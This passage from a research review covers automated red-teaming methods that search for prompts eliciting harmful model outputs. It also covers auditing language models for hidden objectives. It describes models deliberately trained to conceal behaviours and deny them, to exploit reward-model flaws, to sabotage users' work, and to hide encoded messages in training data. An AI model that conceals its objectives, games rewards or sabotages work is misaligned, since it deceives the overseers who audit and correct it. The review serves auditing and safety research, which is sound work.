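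Its practical advantage is that the loss applies to any prompt, whoever wrote it. Lee and colleagues therefore train partly on the investigator's current prompts and partly on stored ones from earlier in training. They also sample some prompts at a higher temperature to find unusual ones. Training on stored prompts can bring back a family that the investigator has stopped producing, whereas ordinary training on fresh samples would have lost it.

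The method is sensitive to $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Lee and colleagues show three grammatical prompts that the classifier scores almost equally. The fluency factor contributes about −26 to the logarithm of the reward for one of them and about −83 for another. Sampling exactly in proportion to reward would make the second about $10^{25}$ times rarer than the first, although a reader would call both normal English. They therefore collect all prompts that pass a minimum for both success and fluency, then retrain the original model to imitate them with equal weight. This takes under 5% of the total training time. It removes the effect of reward differences between the collected prompts, but a family that supplied most of those prompts will still supply most of the output.

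### Removing the estimate of the total

Kwon and colleagues address the estimate $Z_\theta$. Suppose the investigator already writes the receipts prompt and the letter in the right proportions, but $Z_\theta$ is 0.8 instead of 1.6. Both prompts then seem too rare, and each update raises the probability of whichever one the investigator sampled. These updates would cancel out in a large sample, but in a small one, the prompts that were sampled more often by chance gain probability at the expense of everything else.

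Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, compares two prompts at a time, which makes $Z$ cancel:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CTB}}(x_1,x_2)=\left(\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

For the two prompts in the example, the loss is zero when the better one is $0.9/0.7$ times as likely as the other. Kwon and colleagues prove that the pairwise loss has the same optimum as trajectory balance. Like DPO, the pairwise loss learns from pairs, but it specifies how much more likely the better prompt should be, whereas DPO in Li and colleagues' form keeps widening the gap in likelihood.

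Kwon and colleagues also ignore pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because small differences may be noise from the target model or the classifier. Two equally good prompts are then compared only indirectly, through a third, but the investigator no longer trains on the kind of trivial differences that Li and colleagues blamed for the breakdown after many rounds of DPO. Kwon and colleagues also replace the fluency factor with a filter that sets the reward to zero if a prompt's few least likely tokens are too improbable, so prompts that pass get no extra reward for being more common.

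They drew 1,024 prompts from each method and grouped the successful ones into clusters by embedding similarity. The last column divides the number of successes by the number of clusters:

| Method | Success | Clusters | Successes per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 | 313 |
| With the novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 36.8% | 4 | 94 |
| GFlowNet of Lee and colleagues | 93.8% | 17.7 | 54 |
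| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75.3 | 1 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 7 |

Stable-GFlowNet found over seven times as many clusters as the earlier GFlowNet, with almost the same success rate. Jailbreak-R1, a larger model that Kwon and colleagues did not retrain for this target, rarely succeeded, but nearly every success was in a cluster of its own. If Stable-GFlowNet had succeeded only 75 times, it could at best have tied with Jailbreak-R1. The result therefore shows that Stable-GFlowNet combines variety with a high success rate, but not that its successes are more varied than an equal number from Jailbreak-R1.

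The instability of $Z_\theta$ explains only a modest part of the improvement. In the ablation, the investigator found 14 clusters with the original loss and fluency factor. Replacing only the fluency factor with the new filter raised this to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss then raised it to 108, and ignoring nearly equal pairs raised it to 121. Most of the earlier narrowness came from a reward that favored prompts that were likely under the reference model, so an investigator that matched its target distribution better would still have been narrow.

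The clusters also don't correspond to prompt families, because the investigator had no assigned goal and could choose any subject, and embeddings depend strongly on subject. Kwon and colleagues compared methods without clustering, by training the target model to refuse one method's prompts and then testing it with another's. After training on the earlier GFlowNet's prompts, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts still worked. After training on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, 0.03% of the earlier GFlowNet's did. Stable-GFlowNet evidently found most of what the earlier method had found, and much that it had missed.

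### What each approach requires

A novelty reward needs a measure of distance, and the investigator will exploit whatever that measure overlooks. This kind of reward requires no list of strategies, so in principle it can favor a kind of prompt that nobody has thought of. A reward for rare strategies targets prompt families directly, but it requires a list of those families and a model that labels them reliably. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their list is fixed and can't add new strategies during training. With either approach, the investigator must produce an example of a new kind of prompt before training can reinforce it.

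Sampling in proportion to reward needs neither a distance nor a list, but the size of the reward has to be meaningful. Kwon and colleagues report that classifiers may give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3. Suppose 1,000 sensible prompts score 0.9 and a million gibberish ones score 0.2. An investigator that samples in exact proportion would write gibberish 99.6% of the time, because the gibberish prompts have a much larger total reward. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, training with either GFlowNet loss produced no successful clusters without some control on fluency. Ordinary training at a small $\beta$ can tolerate such scoring errors as long as the best prompts score highest.

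None of these experiments used an exact string as the target. An exact string makes proportional sampling easier in one way, because the target model's probability $p_m(y\mid x)$ can serve as a reward that has a clear scale and needs no judge. But sampling in proportion to that probability would still heavily favor copying. For the red panda passage, the earlier figures were 82% with the copying prompt and 0.1% with the natural opening, so the investigator would write the copying prompt 820 times as often as an equally fluent natural opening.

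A novelty reward would need a separate history for each string, so that copying prompts lose reward for all containing it. With the log-probability as the reward, a copying prompt scores $\ln820\approx6.7$ higher than the natural opening. If the two averaged novelty terms can each differ by at most 1 between these prompts, their weight would have to exceed 3.3 to close that gap, whereas a weight of 1 or less was enough for the letter about hoarding. Such a large weight would be less dangerous here than with a yes-or-no judge, because a soup recipe would make the red panda passage so improbable that the bounded novelty bonus could not make up for it.

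## Why coverage matters when auditing for hidden objectives

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew what they wanted the target model to produce, whether an exact sentence about red pandas or behavior that fit a description of hoarding. They only had to find prompts that would elicit it. An auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what the model has learned to do, how it would word its responses, or which situations bring the behavior out.

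Auditors therefore rarely have an exact string to target. An auditor who suspects a hoarding habit can't guess the monologue about receipts word for word, and a prompt that dictates the monologue wouldn't show that the model has the habit. A description is easier to write, but it still requires a hypothesis. If all the auditor's descriptions are about flattery and sabotage, an investigator trained on them isn't trained to look for hoarding, however varied its prompts are. An audit needs to cover the possible behaviors as well as the prompts that elicit each one. Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who built the open-source auditing tool *Petri*, point out that there are far more possible behaviors than researchers can test by hand.

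An auditor also can't tell from one successful prompt whether the behavior occurs in ordinary use or only after that prompt. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to methods that optimize individual prompts, citing Li and colleagues as an example. It argues that such prompts are so finely tuned that users are unlikely to write them, even in a large deployment.

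### A hundred prompts and thirteen families

An invented example shows how much coverage can matter. Suppose there are 13 prompt families, and the target model talks like a hoarder in half of its responses to one of them, the openings of letters to a landlord, but never otherwise. An auditor samples 100 prompts from an investigator and reads every response. If a share $s$ of the prompts belongs to the relevant family, and a fraction $h$ of those prompts elicits the behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ prompts is

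$$1-(1-sh)^n$$

A collapsed investigator writes 88% of its prompts in one family and spreads the rest evenly over the other 12, so 1% of its prompts are letters. Each prompt has a 0.5% chance of revealing the behavior, and 100 prompts have a 39% chance. If the 100 prompts were spread evenly over all 13 families, the chance would be 98%. The collapsed investigator would need about 780 prompts to match that, or 78 million if its share of letters had fallen to one in ten million.

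The result changes if the behavior appears in the family that the collapsed investigator prefers, or if it is rarer:

| Family with the behavior | Rate within the family | Collapsed investigator | Even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 12 rare families | 50% | 39% | 98% |
| The dominant family | 50% | >99.9% | 98% |
| One of the 12 rare families | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| The dominant family | 2% | 83% | 14% |

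When the behavior is common in the dominant family, both investigators find it, so coverage doesn't help. When the behavior is rare there, the investigator that spreads its prompts evenly across families does much worse, because it uses only seven or eight prompts on the family where finding the behavior takes many.

An auditor who doesn't know which family matters should still spread the prompts evenly. Each additional prompt in a family adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, so moving prompts from a crowded family to a neglected one raises the average chance. If all 13 families are equally likely to contain the behavior, spreading the prompts evenly raises that average from 44% to 98% at a rate of 50%, and from 8% to 14% at a rate of 2%. An auditor with good reason to suspect the dominant family should concentrate on it. If the auditor is 90% confident in that family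 and the rate is 2%, the collapsed investigator has a 75% chance of detecting the behavior.

The example also assumes that the auditor recognizes the behavior on sight. Suppose instead that a judge screens the responses and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. In the first row of the table, the collapsed investigator then produces, on average, one false alarm and half a genuine case. An investigator with even coverage also produces about one false alarm, but nearly four genuine cases, which makes a pattern easier to notice.

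### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Testing whether coverage helps in practice requires models whose hidden behaviors the experimenters know but the auditor does not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, all built from Llama 3.3 70B, with four trained for each of 14 behaviors. The behaviors include flattering the user, defending the dignity of inanimate objects more and more as a conversation goes on, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

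The four versions differ in how the model learned the behavior and how it learned to hide it. Half the models trained on 3,000 conversations that show the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others trained on 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, the models trained on documents confessed to the behavior on about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for those trained on conversations. Further training then taught all the models to deny it. Half only imitated responses that gave nothing away, while the other half also learned from examples of confessions to avoid.

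The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, run as an agent that decides for itself which tools to use and what to try next. It is instructed to find the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues call it an investigator agent, but this report uses "investigator" for a model trained to write prompts, which the auditor was not. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if a judge finds that any of them describes the behavior. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs.

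The agent could always chat with the target model. In most conditions it also had one additional tool:

- **Text completion** gives the target model raw text to continue, outside the chat format.
- **User sampling** has the target model write the user's next message instead of a reply.
- **Prefilling** fixes the first words of the target model's reply.

Each of these tools had two versions. In the basic version, the agent wrote every input itself. In the expanded version, another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a varied batch of 20 or 100 inputs, with a hint from the agent if necessary, and the agent received all the results at once.

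| Tools | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat and expanded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and expanded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and expanded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and the basic version of any of the three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and results from *Petri* | 30.9% |

The expanded versions were the three best tools in the study, ahead of every tool that reads or alters the target model's internal activations. One of those lowered success to 22.3%.

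Some behaviors resemble the dominant-family case in the invented example. Flattery and self-promotion appear in ordinary replies, so the agent usually found them through chat alone. It also identified a model's unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Behaviors that depend on a particular situation were harder to find. To detect that a model favors Anthropic staff, an agent with only chat would have to think of claiming to work at Anthropic, and it rarely succeeded.

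The expanded tools helped mostly with the models trained on documents. Expanded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had only imitated safe denials, and in 82.6% on those that had also learned from confessions. For models trained on conversations and on confessions to avoid, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools made the agent worse. These models still showed their behaviors in tests designed to elicit them, so a large batch of varied prompts evidently doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a behavior that is there.

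### Was it the diversity?

Sheshadri and colleagues describe their best tools as ones that generate diverse prompts, but their comparison doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement. The basic and expanded versions of a tool differ in the number of inputs as well as their variety. They also differ in what writes the inputs, because the expanded version uses a model with instructions written for that purpose instead of an agent with many other tasks.

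The number of inputs may well account for much of the difference. In two thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never used it. The agent with the basic version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviors that the expanded version reliably revealed in document-trained models. A tool that sends 100 dull inputs might have narrowed that gap.

In a separate test without the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues had each target model continue the single word "Dear" 50 times, with random sampling. A simple comparison with 50 different openings, continued once each and scored by the same judge, would show how much varied inputs add. They might add little for some models, since random sampling already produces many different letters from one word.

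The agent's success with models that favor Anthropic staff also has another possible explanation. With expanded user sampling, the agent identified this behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The target models had trained on conversations or documents that involved Anthropic researchers, so when they wrote messages as the user, they often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tried that claim itself and saw the difference in treatment. Because the idea for this test came from the target models' training, sampling a single input many times might also have produced it.

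The *Petri* results show that a large number of conversations can still leave gaps in coverage. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the tool's 106 standard scenarios three times on each model and gave the agent the 50 conversations that a judge rated most concerning or bizarre. Many of the scenarios are about high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviors. With these conversations, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it identified the concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

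The scenarios' narrow subject matter is only part of the explanation, because the results also changed what the agent did. When the agent read the summaries, it sent the target model about a third as many messages, and in half of those runs it used them to test ideas from *Petri*, such as self-preservation. It also asked fewer of its own questions, which had previously covered animal welfare.

Even when a prompt elicits the behavior, the agent can misinterpret it. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. The *Petri* summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for a tendency to please the user. Better coverage would not have helped in those runs, because the summaries already contained the evidence.

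### The auditing game

In an earlier test, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a single model to exploit flaws in how reward models score responses, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then had teams of researchers look for this hidden objective, a setup they call an auditing game. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same model to an agent that could chat with it, search its training data and inspect its internal activations. In one successful run, the agent hypothesized that the model recommends bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

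A single agent solved the auditing game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, a kind of narrowing that involved no training. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings.

Some of that increase would come from repetition alone. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of success, at least one succeeds 43% of the time in four attempts and 75% of the time in ten. The parallel agents could therefore reach 42% without dividing up the possibilities or learning from one another. However, the process that combined their findings had to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones, which is harder than just having it among the findings. Anthropic also developed the agent on this game, so the rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

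The result also provides little evidence about prompt diversity, because searching the training data and inspecting activations were the key to solving the game. The evidence on broad prompting comes from a different, breadth-first agent that Anthropic built for its assessment of Claude 4. It holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, without a specified behavior to look for. In a separate test with ten implanted behaviors, it found seven. That test didn't include an agent that held the same number of conversations about fewer subjects, so it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth either.

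Breadth also creates work for people, who have to review the many conversations the agent returns that might be concerning. Anthropic used the agent to produce thousands of simulated interactions when it assessed OpenAI's models. In another trial, Anthropic tested three models that sabotaged their users' work and two harmless ones. It found that the automated agent alone exposed only one of the sabotaging models, while a human auditor correctly distinguished all three from the harmless ones.

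### Rewarding a category instead of a prompt

Novelty rewards keep an investigator's prompts varied by adding a bonus. Abstractive red-teaming, a method from Rahn and colleagues, instead changes the search target to a category of user messages. A category is a short list of attributes in plain language, such as "The query is in English. The query asks about dogs."

One model, the category generator, proposes a category $c$. Another, the query generator, then writes $k=16$ messages $x_i$ that fit it. The target model answers each with a response $y_i$, and a reward model $r$ scores how badly the response violates a stated principle, for example that the assistant should not claim to have a family or a childhood. The category's score is the average:

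$$R(c)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x_i,y_i)$$

Rahn and colleagues trained both generators on 1.4 million messages from public datasets, so that the categories and messages resemble what people write. During the search, they update only the category generator, which they say keeps the messages within a category natural and diverse. The query generator isn't trained on the scores, so it can't converge on a single high-scoring message.

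(For the training itself they use the highest of the 16 scores in place of the average, which in their experience leads to categories with better averages. A likely reason is that the maximum picks up rare failures. If 5% of a category's messages go wrong, a batch of 16 contains at least one failure 56% of the time.)

One category that Rahn and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4 consists of short requests, in Chinese, for a casual essay of a given length about the Spring Festival. The model often responded by recalling its own childhood, with a mother who cleans the house and a father who hangs up decorations. Whether this breaks the principle is debatable, since many people would expect a casual essay about a holiday to be written in the first person. But an auditor can learn much more from the category than from a single prompt. Rahn and colleagues removed its attributes one at a time,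 always dropping the one that mattered least. The request to be concise went first, then the length, the language and the casual style, which left the subject as the attribute that mattered most.

Auditors can also use a category to estimate how often the behavior will occur in use. Suppose one message in 100,000 fits a category and 30% of those trigger the behavior. A billion messages would then trigger it about 3,000 times, but a random sample of 102,400 messages, the budget in Rahn and colleagues' experiments, would have only a 26% chance of including one that does. A search that raises the category's share of the sample can find the problem much sooner. Both of the search methods Rahn and colleagues tested found categories with far higher scores than random sampling did within the same budget.

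Abstractive red-teaming requires the auditor to state a principle first. Rahn and colleagues used 12 principles, each with its own reward model. A hidden objective that violates none of them would receive no score, so the method helps auditors find when a suspected kind of behavior occurs, but not which kinds to suspect.

### Categories can narrow too

Preserving the variety of messages within a category does not guarantee that the search keeps finding different categories. In the version that uses reinforcement learning, the categories become narrower. Rahn and colleagues observed that as the reward rises, training adds attributes to the categories, sometimes ten or more, which makes the messages more alike. The best category in one run specified the tone, language and closing phrase of the message, which made it close to a single prompt.

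The reward encourages this because it measures how often a category's messages go wrong but not how many people would write them. Suppose 100 in a million messages fit a category, and 30% of them go wrong. Narrowing the category to the tenth of these messages that share another attribute might double the failure rate to 60%, but the expected number of failures would fall from 30 in a million messages to 6.

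A KL penalty would counter collapse onto a single high-scoring category by favoring categories that are common in the original data, but Rahn and colleagues left it out because it made training unstable. Without it, nothing in the objective prevents that collapse, though how far it went is unclear. The main comparisons use only the best category from each run, so a category generator that always proposed the same one could do just as well on them.

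The other method involves no training. It keeps the five worst exchanges found so far and asks a language model to summarize what their messages have in common, which becomes the next category. It then tries messages that fit only some of that category's attributes, along with messages from random categories, and updates the five exchanges. Because the number of attributes is fixed, the categories stay more general than those from reinforcement learning, and they usually score a little lower.

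This search converges quickly, and its result depends heavily on its starting point. Rahn and colleagues therefore run 15 searches in parallel and report the best result. An auditor interested in coverage could keep all 15. Results in 12 clearly different categories would suggest that many more remain to be found, while results in only three would suggest that the method has found most of what it can reach.

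### When the wording is known

Auditors sometimes do have an exact string, most clearly when they are looking for memorized text. Perez and colleagues found chatbot replies that leaked training data, which is harmful if the data is private or under copyright. They identified leaks without a judge, by counting any reply that shared 13 consecutive words with a training example. They also found replies that directed users to real phone numbers and email addresses. If the auditor already has the private letter or phone number in question, the exact wording matters, and a program can check for a match without a judge's errors.

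One successful prompt can be enough to show that a model has memorized an exact string. A random ten-digit number has a one in ten billion chance of matching a particular number, so if the target model produces that number from a prompt containing none of it, the model almost certainly learned it in training. The auditor needs coverage only if the search finds nothing, because the model may still have memorized the text and produce it in response to another kind of prompt.

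The search must not be allowed to copy the target text into its prompts, or it will find only prompts that tell the model to repeat it. An auditor could reject any prompt that shares more than a few words with the target. For a longer passage, the auditor could also supply the first half and reward prompts only for the probability the model assigns to the second half.

Knowing the exact string helps less when the auditor wants to learn what triggers it. In one *AuditBench* behavior, the model hides messages about AI welfare, encoded as numbers, in text it believes will be used to train other models. Suppose an auditor finds such a message in a published dataset and suspects a particular model. A search for a prompt that produces that exact string would probably find one that asks the model to repeat the numbers, which reveals nothing about when the model adds the message unasked.

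If the auditor also has a version of the model from before the suspected training, the reward can be the difference between the two:

$$\log p_m(y\mid x)-\log p_0(y\mid x)$$

where $p_0$ is the earlier version. A request to repeat the message might succeed 95% of the time with both versions, which gives a reward of zero. A request for synthetic training data might produce the message 5% of the time with the suspected model and once in a billion times with the earlier one, which gives a reward of 17.7. The rarer prompt wins by a wide margin, although it usually fails to produce the string.

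Even then, the search may not recover the trigger. Several situations can lead to the same string, as Skapars and colleagues found for short outputs, and training can change a model's responses in situations its developers didn't mean to affect. A high reward shows that the two versions differ after this prompt. To find out what the suspected model is reacting to, the auditor would have to vary the prompt, for instance by asking for the same text but saying a person will read it.
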